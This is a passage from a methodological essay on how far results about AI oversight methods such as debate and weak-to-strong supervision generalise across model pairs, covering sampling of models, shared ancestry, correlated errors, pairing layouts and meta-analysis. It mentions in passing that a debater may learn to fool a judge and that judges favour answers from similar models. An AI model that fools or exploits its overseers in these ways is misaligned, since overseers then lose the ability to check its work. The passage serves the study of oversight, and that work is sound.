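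The effect has to be real for that pair, which is harder to establish when researchers search many pairs for an example. Someone who runs independent tests on 20 pairs at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one significant result even if debate has no effect on any of them. A counterexample also has to belong to the population the claim describes. If a claim is about "weaker" models and nobody has defined the word, its defenders can dismiss any awkward result by saying the judge was too weak or not weak enough.

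### Rewriting a title

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro and colleagues, shows how much depends on the kind of claim. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. A judge chose the statement it believed, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debate had two versions, one with the true side first and one with it second.

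In some conditions, the researchers also gave the model judges a general belief about the topic that was true in half of the trials and false in the rest. The table orders the eight judges by their change in accuracy when they were given no such belief. An asterisk marks changes that are significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple tests.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Change, in points | Adjusted p | Change with induced beliefs |
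|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | +5.6* | .044 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | +3.0 | .16 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | −0.5 | 1.0 | +9.9* |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | −1.5 | 1.0 | +7.1* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | −6.3 | .068 | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | −9.6 | .48 | −19.3* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | −11.6 | .17 | −1.9 |
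| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8* | <.01 | −4.4 |

The study includes more than 75,000 model decisions, but most come from other conditions, such as panels of three or seven judges. Each of the first four rows is based on just under 200 verdicts before the debate and the same number after it. GPT-5.2 changed 13 wrong answers to right ones and 2 right answers to wrong ones.

If the title means that no weaker model corrects its judgments through debate, GPT-5.2 is a counterexample, and so are Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o when they start with induced beliefs. GPT-5.2 could be excluded on the grounds that it isn't weaker than Claude Opus 4.5, since Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is narrow for proprietary judges. But a definition of "weaker" based on accuracy before the debate would also have to exclude Claude Sonnet 4, which was right almost exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The abstract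 calls the results for models "mixed," which is more accurate than the title.

An existence claim would be "Debate Can Correct One Weaker Model's Judgments and Corrupt Another's." GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B are enough to support it, although the evidence for GPT-5.2 may be weaker than its p-value suggests. The test treats all 198 verdicts as independent, even though the judge saw each pair of statements twice.

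A title limited to the named pairs could be "With Claude Opus 4.5 Debating, GPT-5.2 Gains Accuracy, Gemma-3-4B Loses It, and Six Other Judges Show No Clear Change." This title is clumsy, but it makes the widest claim the results support without further assumptions. "No clear change" doesn't rule out an effect, since Llama-3.1-8B, one of the six, lost 11.6 points. The claim also needs the words "without induced beliefs," because inducing beliefs changes which judges benefit.

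A claim about the average would be "Debate Does Not Improve the Accuracy of Weaker Judges on Average." The mean of the eight changes is −5.7 points. Treating the judges as a sample from a wider class gives a 95% confidence interval of −13.9 to +2.4, so the data are compatible with a small average benefit. The mean also depends on which judges are included, because it is almost exactly zero for the five proprietary models and −15.3 for the three small open-weight ones. With six small models and two proprietary ones, the study would probably have reported a much larger decline. The average for "weaker AI models" is therefore undefined without a description of the intended mix of models.

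"Most Weaker Models Will Not Correct Their Judgments Through Debate" is a claim about new model pairs. Six of the eight judges failed to improve, counting Gemini 2.5 Pro's half-point drop as a failure. If the eight were independent draws from a population, the 95% interval for the share that fails to improve would run from 35% to 97%, which is too wide to establish that most would fail. Because Claude Opus 4.5 took part in all eight pairs, the interval also doesn't account for variation between debaters.

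Argument order is the most promising candidate in the data for a mechanism claim, as in "Small Models Lose Accuracy in Debate Because They Favor the Argument They Read First." After the debate, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. Its accuracy before the debate was 74.4%, so debate helped only when the true side came first. Gemma-3-4B had a similar gap, 67.7% against 27.3%, but both figures were below its initial 72.3%, so order can't explain its whole decline. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect in the condition with induced beliefs, so its loss of accuracy probably has another cause.

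Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest a different mechanism, in which debate works best when the judge is neither too far below the debater in ability nor too close to it, and Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close. But GPT-5.2 started from the same accuracy and faced the same debater, so the two judges had the same capability gap by the study's only measure of ability on the task. Even so, one gained about 6 points and the other lost about 6. The explanation could still hold under another measure of the gap, but researchers would have to choose it before seeing the results.

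The comparison with consultancy is even narrower. Carro and colleagues head one finding "Debate does not outperform consultancy," but they tested only one model judge, Claude Sonnet 4, with both methods. The title's claim about humans has better support, because 92 people judged debates in the main condition and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. That result supports a claim about how people like those recruited do on average when Claude Opus 4.5 debates. The contrast between people and models is harder to interpret, because models without induced beliefs had much less room to improve.

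### Whether models form a population

The intervals above treat judges as a random factor. The main objection to doing this has four premises:

1. Random-effects inference uses a random sample to estimate the average and spread of a population.
2. Researchers don't draw models at random. They use the ones they know, can afford and can get access to.
3. Few suitable models exist, and a small number of companies train most of them.
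4. The set of models changes with every release, and researchers often care most about models that nobody has trained yet.

The conclusion is that no stable population exists for the average and spread to describe, so random-effects inference has no target.

Researchers often choose models for convenience, and the set of available models changes. The small number of models matters less than it seems to, because 20 models make 380 ordered pairs. Many of these pairs share a model, so they provide far less information than 380 unrelated pairs would. This makes the estimates imprecise, but there is still a defined population for the claim to be about. If someone tested every pair of current models, a claim about those models would need no sampling theory, but a claim about next year's models still would.

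The premise about random sampling is too strict. Carro and colleagues recruited 92 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and accepted only those with English as a first language and an approval rate of 95%. They aren't a random sample of humanity, but few readers would conclude that the results apply only to them. Statisticians can replace random sampling with a weaker condition called exchangeability. Pair effects are exchangeable if swapping the labels on the pairs wouldn't change what a researcher expects before seeing any results. The condition can hold just among pairs that share stated properties. For example, a researcher might have no reason to expect debate to help one 7-billion-parameter judge more than another of the same generation.

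(König and colleagues use "exchangeability" for a different condition, that the models which receive a treatment don't differ in their potential outcomes from those which don't. A study that runs every pair both with and without debate satisfies it by design. A comparison of strong judges with weak ones doesn't, because the two groups differ in much besides strength.)

Models aren't exchangeable when their known properties give reason to expect different effects. Few researchers would have expected Gemma-3-4B and GPT-5.2 to respond alike to a debate, so treating all eight judges as exchangeable is hard to defend. Separating the small open-weight models from the proprietary ones helps, but it leaves only three open-weight models and five proprietary ones, and the five include two GPT models and two Gemini models.

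Release date is another such property. König and colleagues warn that newer models differ from older ones in both architecture and training data, so it is hard to tell what caused an improvement. In Carro and colleagues' study, the two most recent judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, were also the only ones whose accuracy rose without induced beliefs. With only eight judges, this may be a coincidence. If it isn't, an average over models from 2024 and 2025 is unlikely to predict how well later judges perform.

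Another reply is that the population can be hypothetical, consisting of all the models that today's developers might have produced with similar methods but different data, seeds and design decisions. Miller treats test questions the same way. But anyone can imagine a population that suits the results, so the description has to be specific enough for a reader to decide whether a newly released model belongs to the population. A new training method can put next year's models outside it.

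The most modest defense of random effects is that they give a minimum allowance for uncertainty. The five proprietary judges had an average change of +0.05 points. For a claim about those five alone, the published counts of changed verdicts give a 95% interval of roughly −1.8 to +1.9, if errors are independent between judges. For a claim about a wider class, the spread in the five judges' changes gives an interval of −5.6 to +5.7. Even if the five aren't a random sample of that class, the narrower interval isn't justified for it, because using it assumes that debate affects every proprietary judge equally. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 are strong evidence against that assumption. But the wider interval is only a lower bound on the uncertainty about new models, since it can't account for ways in which they differ from all five.

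### Theory instead of sampling

Some of Yarkoni's critics think researchers shouldn't rely on sampling to establish generality. The psychologist Daniël Lakens argued that scientists don't need a representative sample of situations because they work deductively, starting from a theory and testing its predictions. Yarkoni (2020), in *Induction is not optional (if you’re using inferential statistics)*, replied that researchers who use inferential statistics can't use this defense, because those statistics already involve reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones.

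*There is no generalizability crisis* (2022), one of 38 published commentaries on Yarkoni's article, argues that his proposal can't work for the concepts psychologists use. Nobody can list every way of measuring a concept such as working memory, so nobody can define the universe a study is supposed to sample from. *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021) goes further and says generality comes from theories that explain what different cases have in common. It adds that expecting future behavior to resemble past observations is especially risky in psychology, because people behave differently once their knowledge changes.

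That last argument applies fairly strongly to language models, because their developers change them deliberately. If a laboratory trains its next model to judge debates, the average effect for earlier judges may be of little use. A theory of when debate helps could be more useful. Elasky and colleagues, for instance, found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A researcher can measure both abilities in a new pair and predict the result before running a debate. If the critic is clearly better and debate still doesn't help, that pair is evidence against the theory, though a bad prompt could also explain the result.

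A successful prediction for one pair is weaker evidence, because rival theories often predict the same result. Researchers need pairs for which the theories disagree to tell them apart, and many pairs to learn how often the favored theory fails. A theory therefore changes which pairs are worth testing and may reduce how many are needed, but its supporters still have to test it on varied models. When nobody has a tested theory, as with the opposite results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, a claim about new judges depends entirely on how researchers chose the tested judges and how much those judges varied.

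### Writing a constraints-on-generality statement

In 2017, the psychologists Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed that every empirical paper include a "constraints on generality" statement identifying the populations to which its authors expect the findings to apply, and why. Yarkoni observed that psychology papers almost never state such limits. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers experiments on how AI access affects people's performance. It similarly recommends that researchers specify the population, task, organizational context and AI implementation for which they expect a finding to hold, and the additional evidence that would extend it.

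For an oversight paper, the statement should describe the eligible overseers and overseen models separately, since a study may cover one side much better than the other. It should explain how the researchers chose the models, name the baseline and the tasks, and mention any known exceptions. It should also identify a result that would show the claim to be too broad. For Carro and colleagues' model judges, it might read as follows:

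> We intend these results to apply to general-purpose chat models released in 2024 or 2025 that rank below Claude Opus 4.5 on public leaderboards. We chose eight such judges for convenience: five proprietary models and three open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. We tested no large open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of every debate, so we have no evidence about other debaters. We measured effects as changes from each judge's own earlier answers to short factual questions. Effects may differ for tasks that require long reasoning. We expect debate to help some judges in this population and harm others, but we can't yet predict which. We would be wrong if debate helped nearly all of a new set of judges from this population. The average change depends on the proportion of small models. At least two of the small judges favored the argument they read first, so we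 expect different results from studies that use only one order. The most useful extension would be to repeat the study with a second debater.

Carro and colleagues' limitations section covers several of these points, including the narrow gap for proprietary judges and the simplicity of the tasks, but not the reliance on a single debater. Adding "our results may not generalize to other models" would not fix that omission, because the sentence is true of every study and no future result could contradict it.

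Writing the statement before the title also makes it easier to keep the two consistent. "Debate with Claude Opus 4.5 Helps Some Model Judges and Harms Others" is about as short as the published title, and the results for the eight judges support it.

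## Choosing the pairs to test

Once researchers have named the population that a claim describes, they can choose pairs from it in five steps, all of which come before the first result:

1. List the eligible models for each role separately, on a stated date and from a source that others can consult, such as a public leaderboard. Some models will be eligible for both roles.
2. Write down the exclusion rules. Reasonable ones concern price, input length, a retirement date before the end of the experiment, or failure to produce a readable verdict on practice prompts unrelated to the method. Keep excluded models on the list, each with its reason.
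3. Group the remaining models by family and shared ancestry.
4. Decide which properties must vary. A claim about both slightly weaker and much weaker overseers needs both kinds, and it needs them in more than one family, so that a small capability gap doesn't always go with the same developer.
5. Select models by a written rule that ignores results, such as a random draw of one model from each group within each band of ability. The rule should also name a replacement in case a model proves unusable.

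Grouping models by family can change the sample considerably. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested 39 open-weight models from six families, and 14 of them were versions of Qwen2.5. Six models drawn at random from that list would include at least two Qwen models about 72% of the time. Drawing one model from each family avoids this, but it gives Microsoft's single Phi-4 as much weight as all 14 Qwen models together. Researchers should say whether they want to estimate an average over released models, which requires drawing from the whole list, or an average over families, which requires drawing by family.

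### Shared ancestry and shared errors

Two models with different names may have most of their weights in common. A developer can train a base model further and release the result, which someone else may then train further. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) found 455 models with documented links of this kind, in chains of up to three steps, among popular models of up to 3 billion parameters on the sharing site Hugging Face. Documentation doesn't cover every case. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that developers don't have to name a model's base on its information page, and that nobody verifies what they write.

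Researchers can check whether one model descends from another by comparing their weights. *Spanner* (2026) introduces a distance between models' weights and tests it on 83 known parent-child pairs. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs from different laboratories, it detected 98.8% of the parent-child pairs, compared with 66.3% for PhyloLM, which compares models' outputs.

Comparing weights doesn't reveal distillation, in which a model trains on another model's outputs and may pick up its habits but inherits none of its weights. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, count distilled models as unrelated to the models they learned from, and in their benchmarks their weight-based score perfectly separated distilled models from true descendants. That is right for tracing ancestry, but a researcher choosing a sample should group a distilled model with the one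 it learned from. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models by their outputs, using 250 runs of each, so it also works for models that share no weights. Its results suggest relationships to investigate but don't prove them. Outsiders can't examine the weights of hosted proprietary models, and they often can't tell whether a new version of a product was built from the old one.

Models with no known relationship can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they share a developer or an architecture, or are similar in size. One pair of Llama models, apparently built on the same language model, agreed in 97% of such cases. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so a sample of only the best current models may vary less than its list of developers suggests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*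 (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping training data and similar post-training as causes. Some of this correlation would appear among any competent forecasters, because an event nobody could foresee makes them all wrong in the same direction.

Mixing families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how 15 open-weight models from five families judge true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read verdicts from the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type it rose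 from 8.4% to 8.9%. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, this share is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

and the product p₁p₂ depends only on how accurate the models are. Two of the five families contained a single model, which could appear only in cross-family pairs, and these two models were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, the lower error correlation across families remained, and the second classifier's rates became equal at 8.4%. Anyone who wants to compare same-family with mixed-family pairs should therefore include at least two models from each family.

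*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine model judges, with an average error correlation of 0.391, carried as much independent information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 judges would. This figure describes errors on individual items, not pair effects, so it doesn't mean that nine pairs containing those judges provide only as much information as two pairs. Two judges can be wrong about the same questions and still respond differently to a debate. But because judges share errors, pairs tested on the same questions share some of the random error from the choice of questions, and averaging over more pairs doesn't remove it.

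Model pairs are more likely to have similar effects when their models share ancestry. The lineage-tree paper cites evidence that adversarial prompts optimized on a base model work better on its descendants than prompts optimized on unrelated models. A debater that has learned to fool one judge may also fool models related to that judge.

When models' ancestry is unknown, researchers can compare their answers before choosing which pairs to test. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how well a file-compression program could shorten two models' answers together, then removed what length and character frequencies would explain. On all ten benchmarks, pairs whose answers shared less structure tended to choose the same wrong answer less often,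 although the association was modest (an average partial correlation of −0.22). The association grew stronger after they removed each model's own typical level, so the measure captures something about the pair beyond the two models taken separately. The 38 models make 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them, so Tieman and Markou estimated uncertainty by resampling models instead of pairs.

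A workable rule is to group two models if one is derived from the other, both are derived from the same base model, one was trained on the other's outputs, or they are versions of one product. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B then belongs with both the Qwen and the DeepSeek models. Overlapping web data can't define the groups, because nearly every model would be in one group.

### Four layouts

Researchers also have to decide which models to pair. In these diagrams, the rows are four overseers, the columns are four overseen models, and each x marks a pair the researchers test.

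```
One side held constant        Separate pairs
     A  B  C  D                    A  B  C  D
 1   x  .  .  .                1   x  .  .  .
 2   x  .  .  .                2   .  x  .  .
 3   x  .  .  .                3   .  .  x  .
 4   x  .  .  .                4   .  .  .  x

Full grid                     Partial grid
     A  B  C  D                    A  B  C  D
 1   x  x  x  x                1   x  x  .  .
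 2   x  x  x  x                2   .  x  x  .
 3   x  x  x  x                3   .  .  x  x
 4   x  x  x  x                4   x  .  .  x
```

With one side held constant, the difference between two pair effects is

θ(1,A) − θ(2,A) = o(1) − o(2) + c(1,A) − c(2,A)

When all four pairs share the overseen model A, its own departure m(A) cancels out of comparisons between pairs, so it can't explain why they differ. But researchers can't tell whether overseer 1 benefits more from the method in general or only with model A. The average of the four pairs also still includes m(A), which researchers can't estimate from the data. Carro and colleagues' study has this layout, with Claude Opus 4.5 as every debater.

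Separate pairs have no models in common. When their results differ, researchers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the overseer, the overseen model or the combination of the two. But the pairs are as independent as the groups they come from, and an unusual model affects only one pair. The spread of the results, after researchers allow for measurement noise, is a direct estimate of τ.

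A full grid is the crossed design described earlier. Row averages compare overseers across the same four partners, and column averages do the same for overseen models. The difference that remains in a cell after accounting for both averages is the effect of the combination plus noise. Separating the two requires a standard error for each cell and, if the method involves training, repeated runs, because a lucky training run looks the same as a good combination. The 16 cells share models, so they aren't 16 independent observations.

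In a partial grid, researchers leave out some combinations by design. Overseers 1 and 3 share no partner, but researchers can compare them through overseer 2, which shares a partner with each. This works only if a chain of shared partners connects all the models. If overseers 1 and 2 were paired only with models A and B, and overseers 3 and 4 only with C and D, a difference between the two halves could come from the overseers or from the overseen models. A partial grid also makes it harder to detect effects of particular combinations. Describing the overseers and overseen models separately takes seven numbers: one overall average, three differences among the overseers, and three among the overseen models. Eight pairs leave one spare comparison for detecting combination effects, while the full grid leaves nine.

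### Seven models behind 180 results

Goel and colleagues studied how similarity between models affects oversight, and part of their study is a full grid. Their similarity measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), compares the probabilities that two models assign to the options of multiple-choice questions. Observed agreement, c_obs, is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew one according to its own probabilities, averaged over questions. Expected agreement is

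c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × (average of 1/(n − 1))

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the models' average probabilities on the correct option and n is the number of options. It describes two independent models that spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. The measure is then

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

A CAPA of zero means that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and higher values mean more similar mistakes. Without the correction for accuracy, good models would look similar because they are usually right. In the paper's example, two models answer two questions with two options each. One model gives the first option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on the two questions, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first option is correct for one question and wrong for the other. Observed agreement is 0.61, expected agreement is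 0.505, and CAPA is 0.21.

Goel and colleagues first asked whether judges favor models like themselves. The 39 models answered 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, once as multiple choice and once in free form. Nine judges from four families marked the free-form answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. After the researchers controlled for the graded model's multiple-choice accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65 and remained significant for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51% on multiple choice and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%.

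The control for accuracy is imperfect. Goel and colleagues report that the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models did unusually well in free form compared with multiple choice, so the Qwen judge may have been rewarding better answers as well as familiar ones. The graded models are also closely related, since 34 of the 39 are 17 base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Treating them as independent overstates the statistical significance of the results. The favoritism appears with all nine judges, which is better evidence, though three of those judges are Qwen models and three are Llama models.

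The weak-to-strong experiment paired each of four weak supervisors with each of three strong students on 15 language tasks, giving 180 results from 12 model pairs. Each supervisor trained on correct labels for half of the training examples, then labeled the other half for the student. The students' average accuracy rose 7.4 points from 75.1%, ending above the supervisors' average of 79.2%. Students gained less when they had been more similar to their supervisor beforehand (r = −0.85). Controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models weakened the correlation to −0.35 (p < 0.01).

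Only seven models produced all 180 results, and six of them come from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Each supervisor appears in 45 results and each student in 60, so one unusual student would affect a third of the data. According to an appendix, similarity depended mostly on the task and hardly varied between pairs on the same task. The correlation therefore shows mainly that students gain more on tasks where the two models disagree more. It is much weaker evidence that one should look for a less similar supervisor for a particular task. If the data were only as informative as 15 independent tasks, a partial correlation of −0.35 would have a p-value of about 0.2. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established causation, which would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

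Because the grid is complete, it can show what results each layout would have produced. The table covers test questions that the supervisor answered correctly but the strong model got wrong even after training on correct labels. It gives the percentage of these that the student answered correctly after learning from the supervisor. The row and column averages are calculated from the published figures.

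| Supervisor | Gemma-2-9B student | Qwen2.5-7B student | Llama-3.1-8B student | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 45.2 | 34.9 | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.1 | 36.9 | 39.6 | 41.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2 | 36.2 | 41.7 | 41.4 |
| Phi-2 | 50.2 | 44.2 | 44.2 | 46.2 |
| Average | 47.2 | 38.1 | 41.4 | 42.2 |

The student averages span 9.1 points and the supervisor averages 6.1. Adding the two effects predicts every cell to within 2.2 points, so the specific pairing matters little. Testing only the three same-family pairs would have given scores of 45.2, 36.9 and 41.7, and a researcher might have credited the Gemma supervisor with the best result. In the full grid, these three supervisors differ by only 1.3 points on average, and most of the difference between the same-family pairs comes from the students. Testing only the Qwen student would have put Phi-2 7.3 points ahead of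 the next-best supervisor, compared with 2.5 points for the Llama student alone.

### Selections that mislead

Some studies test each group of models on a different task. In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that weak-to-strong training works better when the two models rely on different features of the data. They used ResNet teachers with a CLIP student to estimate age from photographs, ResNet teachers with a DINOv2 student to classify colored digits, and BERT teachers with an Electra student to classify the sentiment of movie reviews. The same pattern appeared in all three settings, which supports their theory. But each student was tested on only one task, so if the benefit is larger in one setting, the cause could be either the student or the task. A reader can spot this problem by drawing a table of students against tasks and checking whether any student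 has more than one entry.

As the BERT teachers grow from 4.4 million to 41.4 million parameters, the measured overlap between their features and the student's falls steadily from 81 to 8.5. Teacher size could therefore explain the results just as well as overlap could.

In other studies, every pair has nearly the same capability gap. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) proposes a way to get better training examples from weak models and describes the method as general. Its main results come from two pairs: Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama models with 3 and 8 billion. The gaps are almost equal when measured by model size, but when measured by average benchmark score before training, they are 12.4 points for Qwen and 4.7 for Llama. However, these pairs also differ in model family. Readers should list the gap for every pair, using the same measure as the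 claim, and check whether it varies within a family.

The paper does test other sizes and reports larger improvements when the two models are closer in size. It also concludes that larger strong models benefit more, but its example compares a pair with 3 and 7 billion parameters to a pair with 1.5 and 3 billion, so the weak model is larger too.

Dropping models after seeing their results is more serious. Goel and colleagues disclose that they also ran three smaller weak models and removed them because students sometimes got worse after training on these models' labels. This removed nine of 21 pairs and left 12 for which the method tends to work. The researchers explain that the removed supervisors were less accurate than the students. They could have measured accuracy before training any student on weak labels and set a rule in advance to exclude such supervisors, which would have limited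 the claim to supervisors more accurate than their students.

They also left some models out of the judging experiment because the models kept crashing the software. A crash probably has little to do with favoritism, so this omission is less worrying. But if a judge refuses to grade transcripts about dangerous subjects, the oversight method has failed for that pair, and leaving the pair out makes the method look more reliable than it is. Readers can compare the original list of models with the results and check whether each missing model was left out for a reason that doesn't depend on the outcome.

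Choosing pairs because a pilot worked on them is harder to detect, and collecting more data on those pairs doesn't correct it. Suppose that debate has no effect on average, that τ is 8 points, and that a laboratory tries ten unrelated pairs with a standard error of 5 points each. If the pair effects follow a normal distribution, the three best pilot results will average about +10 points. If the laboratory then tests those three pairs on thousands of new items, it can expect an average of about +7. The new items remove the luck in the pilot scores, so this result is accurate for those three pairs, but the laboratory has still selected pairs that debate helps more than average. Readers should ask how many pairs the researchers tried and which ones they used to develop the prompts. Researchers can still use a pilot to fix prompts and find bugs, as long as they leave the pilot pairs and their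 close relatives out of the main sample.

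## Estimating an average effect from five pairs

After testing several pairs, researchers usually want an average effect and a margin of error. With only a few pairs, both depend heavily on the method of calculation. Four standard methods give averages between 4.3 and 9.0 points for the five debate results that Elasky and colleagues published in May 2026, and only two of them put the average clearly above zero.

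### What the five numbers measure

All five comparisons follow the design of the Gemini experiment described earlier. A weaker judge labels a strong model's solutions under debate and under consultancy. Debate includes a critic, which is a second copy of the strong model and may agree with the solution, while consultancy has no critic. The researchers used the same solutions in both formats, so a better score under debate can't come from better solutions.

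The average effect applies to a collaborative form of debate, in which the critic is free to agree, and not to debates in which each side must defend an assigned answer. When Elasky and colleagues posted an update in June, a commenter objected that such a critic isn't really an opponent, and the researchers replied that they were testing this collaborative form. They also found that for the more capable pairs, debate worked about as well without rebuttals, so most of the benefit seems to come from the critic's opening statement.

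The score is macro-F1, which combines two F1 scores. For correct solutions,

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts correct solutions that the judge approves, FP counts wrong solutions that it approves, and FN counts correct solutions that it rejects. The second F1 score treats wrong solutions as the ones to be detected. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, multiplied here by 100. If 60.8% of solutions were right, a judge that approved everything would have an accuracy of 60.8%. Its F1 scores would be 75.6 and 0, so its macro-F1 would be only 37.8.

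The same commenter worried that macro-F1 favors debate, because a judge that guesses gets a higher score if it approves and rejects in more equal numbers. In reply, the researchers calculated what random judges would score if they approved solutions as often as the real ones did. For the larger Qwen pair on programming problems, random judges would score 49.8 under debate and 48.7 under consultancy. This bias would explain about 1 of the 14 points by which debate beat consultancy.

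The table gives that difference, or lift, for each pair. "Code" means programming problems from CodeContests+, and "ARC" means the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Lift | 95% interval | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 | 1.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | ARC | 14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 | 4.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC | 15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 | 5.00 |
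| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 | 1.17 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 | 1.66 |

The standard errors are the interval widths divided by 3.92, which is twice 1.96. They and all the pooled results below are new calculations from the paper's published figures.

The researchers acknowledge that five pairs is a small sample, and they base their main explanation on the order of the five results rather than on any single p-value. They interpret the last two lifts to mean that debate didn't help those pairs by more than about 3 to 5 points, rather than that it had no effect.

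### Assuming that every pair has the same effect

Statisticians combine results from separate studies by meta-analysis, a method used widely in medicine. Here each model pair takes the place of a study. In the simplest version, each result counts in proportion to its precision:

average = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/sᵢ²

where yᵢ is the lift for pair i and sᵢ is its standard error. For the five pairs in the order of the table, the weights are 0.288, 0.056, 0.040, 0.726 and 0.364. They add up to 1.474. Multiplying each lift by its weight and adding the products gives 6.39, so the average is 6.39/1.474, or 4.3 points. Its standard error is 1/√1.474, or 0.82, which gives a 95% interval of 2.7 to 5.9.

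This calculation is a good way to estimate one effect that all five pairs share. The five lifts are too different for that to be plausible. A standard check is Cochran's Q, which adds up the squared distances from the average, each multiplied by its weight:

Q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − average)²

If all pairs had the same true effect, Q would be about 4 on average, one less than the number of pairs. The observed value is 51.0, and chance alone would produce a value this high less than once in a billion repetitions.

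The weighted average can be interpreted without assuming a shared effect, as Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook for medical reviews. But the average then describes only the five tested pairs, and the weights become hard to justify. The gpt-oss pair gets 49% of the total weight and the smaller Qwen pair 25%, while the Gemini and Claude pairs together get 6.5%. The weights differ partly because the code test has nearly 1,000 problems and the ARC test only 120, and the number of problems in a test is unrelated to how many models resemble gpt-oss.

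The weights also give more influence to pairs with small effects. The larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair faced almost the same number of programming problems, but their standard errors are 1.86 and 1.17. In a paired comparison, the noise comes mostly from problems where the two formats lead to different verdicts. If debate changes few verdicts for a pair, that pair tends to have a small lift and a small standard error, so it gets more weight in the average.

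### Letting the effect differ between pairs

The simplest alternative is to weight each pair equally. The lifts add up to 44.9, so their mean is 9.0 points. Their standard deviation is 7.70, and dividing this by √5 gives a standard error of 3.44. For a mean of five values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.776 instead of 1.96, as explained below. The interval is 9.0 ± 9.6, or −0.6 to 18.5, and the p-value is about 0.06.

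This method doesn't need the separate standard errors, because noise in the individual lifts also makes them more spread out, and the standard deviation includes that spread. Its drawback is that a noisy lift counts as much as a precise one.

Random-effects meta-analysis is a compromise between equal weights and weights based only on precision. It treats each true effect as a draw from a population with mean μ and standard deviation τ, the between-pair spread. The measured lift then varies around μ with variance τ² + sᵢ², and the weight becomes

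wᵢ* = 1/(τ² + sᵢ²)

Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird published the best-known way of estimating τ² in 1986. It compares Q with the value expected if all effects were equal:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ)

Here k is the number of pairs, and τ² is set to zero if the formula gives a negative number. For the debate results, the top of the fraction is 51.05 − 4 = 47.05 and the bottom is 1.474 − 0.507 = 0.967. The estimate of τ² is therefore 48.7, and τ is about 7.0 points.

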